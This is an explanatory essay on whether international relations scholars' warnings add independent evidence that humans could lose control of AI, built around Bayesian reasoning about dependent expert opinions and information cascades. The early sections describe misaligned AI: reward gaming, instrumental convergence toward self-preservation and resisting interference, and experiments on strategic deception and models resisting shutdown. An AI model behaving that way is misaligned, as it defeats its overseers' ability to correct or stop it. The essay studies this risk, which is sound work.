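# Do international relations scholars add independent evidence that humans could lose control of AI?

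## Loss of control, security scholars and the question of independence

"Loss of control" of artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothesised outcome in which AI systems act in the world and no person, company or government can stop or redirect them. Computer scientists have raised versions of this worry since Alan Turing's day. Scholars of international relations (IR), the field that studies war, deterrence and arms control, came to it late. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that IR scholars have overwhelmingly written about "narrow AI", meaning systems that work only in specific domains. Since 2023, however, more IR scholars and think tank analysts have treated loss of control as a real danger. Several of the best-known computer scientists and AI executives also issued public warnings about advanced AI in 2023.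 The IR scholars' concern gives an outsider a new reason to worry if they reached it by themselves, but mostly repeats an existing reason if they took it from the computer scientists.

### What the claim says

The closest thing to an agreed definition comes from an assessment that governments launched at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems end up running outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". So a chatbot that threatens a user until its developer switches it off does not qualify. The definition does not specify how bad the outcome would be. Some experts take the possibility of human extinction seriously, while others think catastrophic versions are implausible, either because AI will never acquire the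 necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Other definitions of loss of control set a lower threshold. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could cover the loss of control over a single model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), goes further. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most tasks). On this definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. Two scholars who both call loss of control a real danger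 may therefore agree on little that is specific. Bengio and colleagues describe the stronger claim, and the support for that claim is in dispute here.

Most accounts of how people could lose control of AI begin with misalignment, in which a system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their goals line by line, and training can go wrong in at least two ways. Sometimes the reward is a poor stand-in for what the developers want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the example of an agent in a racing game that was rewarded for points and learned to go in circles collecting them instead of racing to the finish. Sometimes the system learns the wrong lesson from its examples. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved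 the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin.

Neither agent endangered anyone. Getting from such failures to a loss of control requires a further argument, usually called instrumental convergence. As Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an agent that pursues its goals strongly enough will tend to gather resources, keep itself running and resist interference, since all of these help with almost any objective. They also distinguish misalignment from loss of control. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but engineers might still control a misaligned one if their safety measures are good enough.

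### A technical premise and a political premise

The claim that humans will lose control of AI therefore rests on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Developers will build capable AI systems that are misaligned and hard to control.
2. States and companies will fail to prevent or contain such systems.
3. Therefore humans will lose control of AI.

Premise 1 is the technical premise and premise 2 is the political premise. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They list three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems have the abilities to undermine control, they have a propensity to use those abilities harmfully, and people deploy them where the systems have the opportunity to do so. Abilities and propensity fall under the technical premise. Deployment falls mostly under the political one, because economic incentives, strategic pressure and the hope of a lasting advantage from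 early adoption all affect decisions to deploy.

The argument does not cover every route to loss of control. Somebody might deliberately instruct a system to escape control, and that system need not be misaligned. Bengio and colleagues also recognise a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer steer. A political scientist might have a lot to say about this without any view about misaligned machines. But the warnings that started the current debate mostly concern machines that people cannot restrain.

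A hypothetical example shows why the division matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the technical premise is true and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that states and companies will fail. She then puts the probability of losing control by this route at 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. If IR scholars persuade her that governments are much worse at this sort of thing than she had supposed, and she raises the 50 per cent to 90, her estimate rises to 18 per cent. Evidence about governments could not raise it above 20 per cent, the probability she gives the technical premise, so she would need evidence about the machines to go higher.

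Machine-learning researchers are better placed than international relations scholars to supply evidence that humans could lose control of AI, partly because interpreting the experiments takes knowledge of how the models work. A model that deceives its overseers in an experiment, for example, may be pursuing a goal or may be matching patterns in an artificial prompt. Uuk and colleagues collected 19 recent experimental studies relevant to eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of them independently rated each study on whether the test measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength and direction of the evidence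 rather than a probability and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Machine-learning researchers know more about the technical premise than anyone else, but they don't know enough to agree about it.

IR scholars have seldom had reason to learn any of this. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) writes that he is "not equipped" to speak with confidence about how likely it is that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks) will be developed soon. His field does study how rival states behave when each fears that the other will get ahead, why they sign or refuse arms agreements, and how they cheat on them. Those questions are central to the political premise. That premise also mentions the conduct of companies, about which economists and lawyers presumably know at least as much.

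The division is not strict. Whether anyone builds a misaligned system depends partly on how much time developers spend on safety, and Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China could lead developers to lower their safety standards to keep up. An IR scholar who thinks such a race likely therefore has some reason to think the technical premise more likely too. But that reason concerns only how careful developers will be. International relations offers no special insight into how hard it is to align a system when developers are careful.

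### The warnings of 2023

Famous people publicly endorsed the technical premise on three occasions in 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world and later the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, signed it on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March.

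On 1 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI systems, said he had left Google to talk freely about the dangers of AI. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he worried about convincing fakes, lost jobs and malicious users as well as control. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away, and he said scientists should not expand AI further until they understood whether they could control it.

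The third event, on 30 May, was a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Goudarzi counted more than 350 names.

The sentence mentions neither misalignment nor loss of control, so a signature does not show which premise, if any, the signatory had examined. The press release also counts political scientists among the signatories. An outsider who later reads an article on world politics in which one of them warns about AI should not count it as a warning from someone new. These warnings could have influenced scholars' views of the political premise as well as the technical one, because the pause letter's signatories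 described AI laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race", which is a claim about politics and business.

### One thermometer or two

If two thermometers from different makers both read 30 degrees, that is a good reason to be more confident that the room is at 30 degrees. If a second person instead reads 30 from the same thermometer, that rules out a misreading by the first person but doesn't show that the thermometer works.

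The question is which of these cases IR scholars resemble when they say that humans could lose control of AI. There is also a case in between, where the second thermometer was set by the first and inherited its error. Shared reading can have this effect. The notes to the pause letter list the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and Rendall and colleagues refer their readers to the same two books for an overview. A mistake in those books could turn up in both the letter and Rendall and colleagues' work without either copying the other. How much the second thermometer's reading adds depends on how far the two tend to err together, a relationship that probability theory can make exact. No published study appears to have measured this tendency directly for IR scholars.

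Much depends on how a scholar uses the technical premise. Suppose an editor asks an arms control specialist to write about advanced AI. She might use the premise in four ways, and an invented line from her article will illustrate each.

- She may abstain: "Whether anyone will build such machines is a question for engineers, and I take no view on it."
- She may reason conditionally: "If such machines are built, rival governments will not agree on inspections in time."
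- She may defer: "Leading computer scientists expect machines that we cannot control, so governments must prepare for them."
- She may assess: "I have gone through the experiments in which models resisted shutdown, and the settings were too artificial to show much."

Abstaining provides no evidence for or against the technical premise. Conditional reasoning doesn't either, but it can be excellent evidence for the political premise. In terms of the invented numbers above, it is relevant to the 50 per cent but not the 20. Newspaper coverage tends to drop the "if", so a scholar who worked out what would follow from uncontrollable machines is reported as expecting them.

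To defer is to hold a belief because someone thought to know better holds it. This can be reasonable, as when patients trust their doctors, and an IR scholar who distrusted every computer scientist would not be thinking more carefully than one who trusted Hinton. But a scholar who defers adds no independent evidence that humans could lose control of AI. At most, her trust is modest evidence that the computer scientists looked credible to an intelligent outsider. She can add evidence of her own only by assessing the technical premise, and her assessment may lower the reader's credence.

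Texts often combine these approaches. Weisiger abstains and then reasons conditionally. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' obligation to regulate AI, cites Hinton's warning that machines will soon surpass human intelligence, then briefly argues that humans owe their dominion over the planet to intelligence. Only the forecast depends on his authority. Some documents do not show which approach their writers took. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists loss of control to "rogue superintelligence" among six security risks, alongside cyberattacks and great-power war. Such an entry is a sign that a community has come to treat the claim as serious, for whatever reason.

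### Three groups that reports run together

The speaker's profession also matters. IR scholars are academics, such as Weisiger, a professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania. Security analysts work at think tanks and research institutes. For example, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) wrote *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which covers the warning signs of a loss of control, for the Institute for Security and Technology. Practitioners are current and former officials and officers who work or have worked on national security, such as a treaty negotiator or the commander of a missile-warning unit. People move between these jobs, so they are best classified by the post they held when they wrote or answered questions.

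Writers often treat AI specialists, international relations (IR) scholars and national security specialists as one body of "security experts". Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers from all three groups, and its opening summary presents what "the authors collectively argue". That is a natural way to introduce a volume, but it does not show what the IR scholars think or whether they formed their views independently of the AI specialists.

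The groups probably differ in how they could get evidence of their own. An AI policy analyst is more likely than a professor of international relations to have read the technical studies, and so to be able to assess them. She is also more likely to talk regularly with people at AI companies, who may be the source of her view. A practitioner may have seen classified reports that the other two cannot see, so her opinion could be independent in a way no outsider can check. These are guesses from the nature of the work, and individuals will vary. But they are reason enough not to treat a poll of think-tank staff as evidence about professors, or a professor's article as evidence about what generals believe.

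## How much a second opinion adds when it may rest on the first

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how far a new piece of evidence should change a person's credence, which is her degree of belief stated as a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 10 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, because the person thinks the claim nine times as likely to be false as true. In this form the rule is:

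odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 3 triples the odds that the claim is true, and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Opinions are evidence, so the same rule applies to them.

### A scholar who assesses and a scholar who copies

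Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an observer gives the technical premise a credence of 10 per cent. AI scientists then issue a warning. She thinks they would do this with probability 0.6 if the premise is true and 0.2 if it is false, a ratio of 3. Her odds therefore rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and her credence to 25 per cent.

Now an IR scholar endorses the premise as well. The observer has already used the warning and must not use it again. So she has to ask how likely the scholar was to endorse the premise given that the scientists had warned of it:

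likelihood ratio of the endorsement = P(endorsement | warning, premise true) / P(endorsement | warning, premise false)

Suppose an observer who has already heard the scientists gives the premise a 25 per cent chance of being true. If a scholar assesses the premise by going through the experiments and arguments herself, she might endorse it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Because her endorsement is twice as likely if the premise is true, it raises the observer's odds from 3:9 to 6:9, which is a credence of 40 per cent. If she copies the scientists, she might endorse the premise with probability 0.8 whether it is true or false. She is then more likely to endorse it, but her endorsement adds no evidence and the observer's credence stays at 25 per cent.

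The copier's endorsement is some evidence on its own. Suppose she endorses the premise only after the scientists have warned of it. Then she endorses it with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if it is true and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it is false, so the ratio is again 3. Someone who missed the warning and read only the copier's article should therefore move from 10 to 25 per cent, just as if she had read the warning. But if she read both and multiplied the ratios, she would count one warning twice, getting 3 × 3 = 9, which takes the odds to 9:9 and her credence to 50 per cent.

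An observer usually cannot tell whether a scholar is an assessor or a copier. If she thinks the two equally likely, the probability of an endorsement is 0.70 if the premise is true (the average of 0.6 and 0.8) and 0.55 if it is false (the average of 0.3 and 0.8). The ratio is about 1.27, so an endorsement raises her credence in the premise from 25 to about 30 per cent. This is below 32.5, the midpoint between 25 and 40, because copiers endorse more readily than assessors do, and so the endorsement also raises the probability that the scholar is a copier, from 50 to about 68 per cent.

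On the same assumptions, an assessor declines to endorse the premise with probability 0.4 if it is true and 0.7 if it is false, so her refusal would lower the observer's credence from 25 per cent to 16. The copier's refusal would leave it at 25. A scholar's agreement can raise the observer's credence only if her disagreement would have lowered it.

How the observer heard of the endorsement also matters. Suppose that ten scholars assess the premise without influencing one another, each with the probabilities above, and that a newspaper interviews one who endorses it. The probability that at least one of the ten endorses it is almost 1 if the premise is true and about 0.97 if it is false. The interview therefore provides almost no evidence, even if the scholar did her work with great care, because the newspaper could nearly always have found a scholar who endorsed the premise, whether or not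 it was true.

### Goldman's follower and the replies

The argument about copiers has a general form in philosophy. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. His objection to choosing the one with more supporters among other experts begins with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a layperson has taken account of the guru's opinion, a thousand followers give her no further reason to share it, even though they are exactly as reliable as the guru.

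Goldman's proof splits the likelihood ratio for two agreeing opinions into two factors, the ratio for the guru's opinion and the ratio for the follower's opinion given the guru's. A blind follower agrees with probability 1 whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second factor is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. Goldman extends this to followers who don't always agree. A follower who agrees with a probability of only 0.8 or 0.4 still adds nothing if that probability is the same whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", and the copier in the example above is one.

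Another opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first expert when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The holder may reach his belief independently of the first expert, as when two eyewitnesses see the same event or two researchers run separate experiments. Or he may listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first expert never considered, and find that the objections fail. IR scholars don't run experiments on AI models, so any evidence they add for the technical premise will nearly always come from testing the scientists' reasons.

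John Pollock, another philosopher, suggests that a layperson who knows nothing about how experts formed their views may assume their opinions are independent until she learns otherwise, and so may count how many experts hold each view. Goldman, who reports this suggestion, disagrees because people in the same field very often take ideas from the same third person or group, even if neither influences the other, and a layperson can know that this is common. Pollock's default looks especially weak for IR scholars who write about loss of control, because the warnings of 2023 were public and these scholars have almost certainly heard of them.

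Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle is true in general. Alves and Posselt set out his reasoning in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. Goldman assumes that a claim is no more likely to be true once the layperson learns that the follower agrees with it. Coady thinks this assumption is unjustified, because the follower may be good at judging which experts to trust. When sensible people trust a weather forecaster because they know her record, their trust is a reason to believe her forecast, even though they could not have made it themselves.

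Coady is right about such followers, but Goldman derives the equality from his stipulation that the follower is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false. A good judge of forecasters does not fit that stipulation. To see why, suppose the observer is unsure whether the AI scientists are sound judges of the technical premise. If they are sound, they warn with probability 0.9 when the premise is true and 0.1 when it is false. If they are unsound, they warn with probability 0.3 either way. She thinks the two possibilities equally likely, so the average probabilities of a warning are 0.6 if the premise is true and 0.2 if it is false, as before, and a warning raises her probability for the premise from 10 to 25 per cent.

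An IR scholar who never looks at an experiment can still add evidence if she is good at judging which scientists to trust. In this example, she knows something about the scientists and endorses their warning with probability 0.8 if they are sound and 0.4 if they are not. A warning comes from sound scientists three times in four if its premise is true, but only once in four if it is false. She therefore endorses the warning with probability 0.7 if the premise is true and 0.5 if it is false. Her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which raises the observer's credence in the premise from 25 to about 32 per cent.

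The scholar's endorsement can raise the observer's estimate only so far. If the observer had known from the start that the scientists were sound, their warning alone would have taken her to 50 per cent and the endorsement would have added nothing. So in this example, no number of scholars vouching for the scientists could take her past 50 per cent. For the endorsement to add anything, the scholar must also know something about the scientists that the observer does not. Geoffrey Hinton's reputation is well known, so a scholar who trusts him because of it tells the observer nothing new.

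Jennifer Lackey attacked the principle more broadly in 2013. According to Christensen and Lackey's *Introduction* to a volume on disagreement (2013), she rejects the assumption that several people's disagreement with you counts for more than one person's only if their beliefs are independent. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) explains her argument with an exam. Anna gives one answer to a logic problem, and Beth and Chad give the opposite one. All three are about equally good at logic, but Chad copied from Beth. If he checked her answer, or at least considered whether she was a reliable person to copy, his agreement is worth something. If he would have copied any nonsense she wrote, he is not a competent judge, and his opinion is worthless for that reason. Lackey concludes that, either way, we don't need a special principle that dependent opinions do not count.

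Barnett accepts much of what she says about the thoughtful copier but disagrees with her about the thoughtless one. If Beth is good at logic, a student who copies her blindly will get as many answers right as Beth does. The student is irrational but just as accurate, so anyone who measures competence by accuracy needs another explanation of why his answer adds nothing.

In Barnett's other example, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, without copying one another. They all use the same rule, which is right 90 per cent of the time and which nobody misapplies. If one of them says that a particular chicken is male, you should be 90 per cent confident that it is, and you should be no more confident if all of them say so. This is true even if they discovered the rule separately and never met. Barnett thinks the important question is whether you could have predicted their agreement.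 If you could have been certain that Chad would agree with Beth, their two opinions together are worth the same as Beth's alone.

Chad, the thoughtful copier, adds evidence with his answer only if you didn't already know that he found Beth reliable, because copying her reveals that he did. His good opinion of Beth would have counted just as much if he had been ill on the day of the exam and given no answer. Likewise, Coady's good judge of forecasters adds evidence because her agreement reveals her judgment of the forecaster.

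Agreement can also be worthless even when it was not certain in advance. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it lands on six, in which case he writes the opposite. Chad is right more often than not, and his answer is somewhat unpredictable, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from his only how the die fell. Goldman's condition is easier to apply here. Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1.

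Barnett argues that we should judge whether opinions are dependent, not whether people are. He imagines that Chad copies Beth's answer whenever she marks it as one of her most confident, and otherwise works through the problem himself. Chad's agreement counts as additional evidence only when he has worked through the problem. Similarly, if an IR scholar defers on the technical premise but thinks for herself about the political one, only her opinion on the political premise counts.

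### Counting groups of opinions

Most real pairs of opinions lie between copying and full independence. Barnett gives the range for two people who are each right five times in six on a yes-or-no question. One person's answer justifies about 83 per cent confidence. If the second person agrees because he copies the first, confidence stays at 83 per cent. If he agrees and their errors are unrelated, it rises to about 96 per cent. If he sometimes copies, it is somewhere in between. Agreement can justify even more confidence when the two people have complementary skills and so seldom make the same mistake.

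For larger groups it helps to have a single number. Suppose n scholars each estimate the same quantity, such as the number of years until someone builds AGI. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors average out to zero over many questions, and they all have the same variance σ², which is the average of the squared error and so measures inaccuracy. Every pair of errors has the same correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The observer takes the average of the n estimates. The variance of that average has a contribution σ² from each of the n scholars and a contribution rσ² from each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, all divided by n²:

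variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If the observer had instead averaged the estimates of m scholars who were just as accurate but whose errors were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten opinions with a correlation of r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. As more opinions are added, the number of independent opinions they are worth approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, so with r = 0.5 it never exceeds 2.

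| Number of scholars | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Two scholars whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide exactly as much evidence as ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding scholars helps only up to a limit because each error can be thought of as the sum of a part that all the scholars share and a part specific to each. Averaging their estimates shrinks the specific parts towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. If every estimate rests on one mistaken forecast, the hundredth scholar does no more to correct it than the tenth. Scholars can share errors without copying one another. Barnett describes a class whose teacher explains some topics well and others badly. The students tend to get the same questions wrong, even though they never look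 at one another's papers.

The result comes from decision analysis. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. A later note, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), credits them with an algebraic formula for what one more correlated expert contributes. The formula for m above is the simple case in which all the experts are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated.

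Neither assumption is likely to hold for real scholars. Suppose five of the ten repeat one source word for word and the other five are independent of it and of one another. The average correlation over all pairs is then about 0.22, and the formula gives an effective number of 3.3. But an observer who knew this pattern would count the five repeaters as one opinion and add the other five, for a total of six. The formula gives a lower number because it is based on weighting all ten estimates equally. Scholars also differ in accuracy, and one who has studied the experiments closely may provide more evidence than all the others together. If everybody leans the same way, say because only worried people choose to write on the subject, the errors do not average out to zero and the formula overstates how much evidence the group provides.

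With some care, one can use the effective number in Bayes' rule. Suppose ten scholars each report how strongly their evidence favours the technical premise, and their errors are normal. All ten reports are identical, and each alone has a likelihood ratio of 2, given the scientists' warning. If the scholars' errors are unrelated, the ratios multiply to 2^10, or 1,024, and the observer's probability rises from 25 per cent to more than 99. If r = 0.5, the combined ratio is only 2^1.8, or about 3.5, and her probability rises to 54 per cent. At that correlation, no number of such reports would take it above 57. Her conclusion therefore depends far more on r than on the number of scholars.

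### Copying a conclusion and reading the same evidence

Two scholars' errors may be correlated because one adopted the other's conclusion, or because both studied the same public evidence. Either could produce the same correlation, but a scholar who studies the evidence can catch mistakes that one who only adopts the conclusion will repeat.

Suppose there is one body of experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown. Read correctly, the experiments would favour the technical premise with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, since artificial test conditions sometimes make the results misleading. Each careful reader interprets them correctly 90 per cent of the time. An observer who starts at 10 per cent and hears from one reader that the experiments favour the premise should move to 24 per cent. If someone repeats what that reader said, she should stay at 24. If a second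 person reads the experiments independently and agrees, she should move to 30. A third such reader would bring her to 31, and she should stay at about 31 however many more agree, because by then she is practically certain what the experiments show but still unsure whether they were misleading.

A second opinion adds much more when it rests on separate experiments. If the other person had interpreted a different body of evidence, just as good as the first and with unrelated flaws, her agreement would have taken the observer to 47 per cent instead of 30. Readers of the same studies can catch each other's misreadings, as the three raters in Uuk and colleagues' review could do for the 19 papers they scored, but they can't correct for a flaw in the studies that none of them can see.

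Wright (2024) argues in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that ten identical experts who each decide for themselves are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. A group is less likely to accept a false hypothesis, he argues, when its members have different skills and background knowledge and so raise different objections. On this view, an IR scholar could be a useful reader of the AI literature because she is not a computer scientist. That seems doubtful for the details of an experiment on a neural network. It is more plausible for a scenario in which officials must decide during a crisis whether to shut down a system that their rivals also have, but there she would mostly be assessing the political premise.

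Many scholars will have read an argument, perhaps in one of the well-known books on superintelligence, and found it convincing without studying the experiments. Wright would still count such a scholar as thinking for herself, provided that she examined the argument and did not just take the writer's word for its conclusion. Barnett asks how likely she was to be persuaded if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. Her agreement adds very little if the writer is so charismatic that she would have been persuaded either way, but it may add a good deal if she is hard to persuade and often recognizes weak arguments.

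Contact between experts does not always reduce the value of their agreement. Wright rejects a published proof that groups of more autonomous experts are more reliable. Experts who influence one another agree more often, and the proof assumes, without giving a reason, that they do so only on false hypotheses. They might also agree more often on true ones, for example because one expert can rule out an alternative that the others could not have ruled out alone. So an IR scholar who attends workshops with AI researchers may become both less independent of them and more accurate. Which effect is larger depends on whether the workshops correct mistakes or spread them, and we can't tell which by counting the people who came away agreeing.

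## Experiments on following others and on counting one source twice

In an information cascade, people choose in sequence, and from some point on each of them ignores her own evidence and follows those before her. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that this can be the best choice for each person. They note that the economist Abhijit Banerjee independently modelled herd behaviour in the same way. The 1992 paper gives the example of a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a manuscript. The referee should think a little worse of the manuscript, because neither referee can judge its quality perfectly. A third referee who learns of two rejections should think worse of it still, and may reject it even though he likes it.

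### How a sequence of careful people goes wrong

In the simplest version of the model, each person must either adopt some practice or reject it, and adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Everyone receives a private signal, a hint about the right choice, and sees the choices of all those ahead of her but not their signals. She wants only to choose correctly, and tosses a coin if her evidence is evenly balanced. Let the signals be right two times in three, and let adopting be the right choice. The sequence then goes like this:

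1. The first person has only her signal, so she follows it and adopts with probability 2/3.
2. The second person can work out the first person's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with it, he makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. He therefore repeats a right choice with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, and a wrong one with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.
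3. Both of them adopt with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, and both reject with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they differ.
4. If both adopted, the third person adopts whatever her signal is. Two adoptions are 2.5 times as likely when adopting is right as when it is wrong (5/9 against 2/9). A signal against adopting has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, which still leaves odds of 1.25 to 1 in favour.
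5. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted in any case. He learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first. Eventually a pair agrees, and pairs that agree are right five times for every two times they are wrong. A long sequence therefore settles on the right answer with probability 5/7, or 71 per cent. Someone who followed only her own signal would be right 67 per cent of the time, so seeing the choices of hundreds of predecessors improves her chances by less than five percentage points.

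A cascade usually starts quickly. The probability that none has started after ten people have chosen is (2/9)^5, or about 1 in 1,800. Cascades happen because people see one another's choices but not their evidence. If eleven people shared their signals and went with the majority, they would be right 88 per cent of the time, and 101 people would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

An observer who sees ten people adopt one after another, and knows that they are in a cascade, should therefore multiply her odds by 2.5. If she mistook the ten choices for independent signals, she would multiply her odds by 2^10, or 1,024. The effective number of opinions among the ten is about 1.3.

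Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. Suppose everyone is adopting, and someone publishes a study that points the other way and is no more reliable than one person's private signal. The public odds in favor of adopting fall from 5:2 to 5:4. The next person whose own signal is against adopting now has odds of 5:8, so she rejects, which ends the cascade. Someone whose private signal is right more than five times in seven can also break the cascade without a new study, because she does better to follow her signal than the crowd. A field that reached a mistaken consensus this way should therefore be easy to correct, provided that somebody shows the others new evidence.

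### Cascades in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) turned the model into a game. Each player privately saw a draw from one of two urns, without knowing which urn it was. The players then announced their guesses in turn, and those who guessed the right urn earned money. A cascade formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational for later players to ignore their own draws.

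Later experiments showed that people follow others less readily than the model predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and looked at situations in which players would have earned more by following others than by following their own signals. Players chose wrongly in most of these cases. On average, they went against their own signals only when the odds that the signals were wrong were better than 2 to 1, whereas someone who cared only about being right would do so at anything above even odds.

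Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, accept this finding but think he overstated it. The experimenters had told the players how accurate the signals were, but Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy from the draws that happened to occur, which distorted his figures for what each choice was worth. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values to reanalyse mostly the same data, 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that players who should have gone against their own signals did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis. The average player went against their own signal once the odds that it was wrong reached about 1.6 to 1, a lower threshold than Weizsäcker had estimated. The mistakes also lost players fairly little money. They earned 87 per cent of what the best choices would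 have brought them when they should have followed others, and 93 per cent when they should have followed their own signals.

Sticking with their own signals against the crowd costs the players money but helps anyone who is watching them. In the model, nobody's agreement adds evidence once a cascade has begun. Suppose instead that a player whose signal conflicts with the crowd joins it only 60 per cent of the time. If signals are right two times in three, she agrees with the crowd with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.87 when it is right, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.73 when it is wrong. She is therefore about 1.2 times as likely to agree with a crowd that is right, and five such agreements together provide slightly more evidence than one independent signal.

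Most of this evidence comes from low-stakes games without experts. As an exception, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran the game with financial professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade and compared them with students. The professionals were better at judging how much information lay behind earlier choices. Coady's good judge of forecasters needs this skill, and it would make expert followers more valuable than they are in the model. But a trader learns within hours or days whether she was right to follow someone, while an IR scholar who follows computer scientists on loss of control may never find out, so she may not develop the same skill.

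### Readers who count one source several times

An outside observer who reads the scholars sees all their opinions at once, rather than making her judgment in turn. She has to notice when several of those opinions come from one source.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people can avoid counting one source twice when it should be easy. They paid participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an estimate, with unrelated errors. One group of participants saw all four estimates. The other group saw computer A's estimate and three messages, each giving the average of A's estimate and one of the other three. Doubling each message and subtracting A's estimate recovers the original estimates, so both groups had the same information and should have given the same answers.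 Participants knew how the messages were produced and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

A person who overlooks the overlap and averages the four messages gives A's estimate a weight of 5/8 and each of the others 1/8, when each should get 1/4. In one round the true number was 10,000 and A's estimate was only 2,543. The group that saw the four estimates separately gave a median answer of 7,232, which was also the average of the estimates. The other group's median answer was 6,200, which lies between that average and 4,888, the average of the messages.

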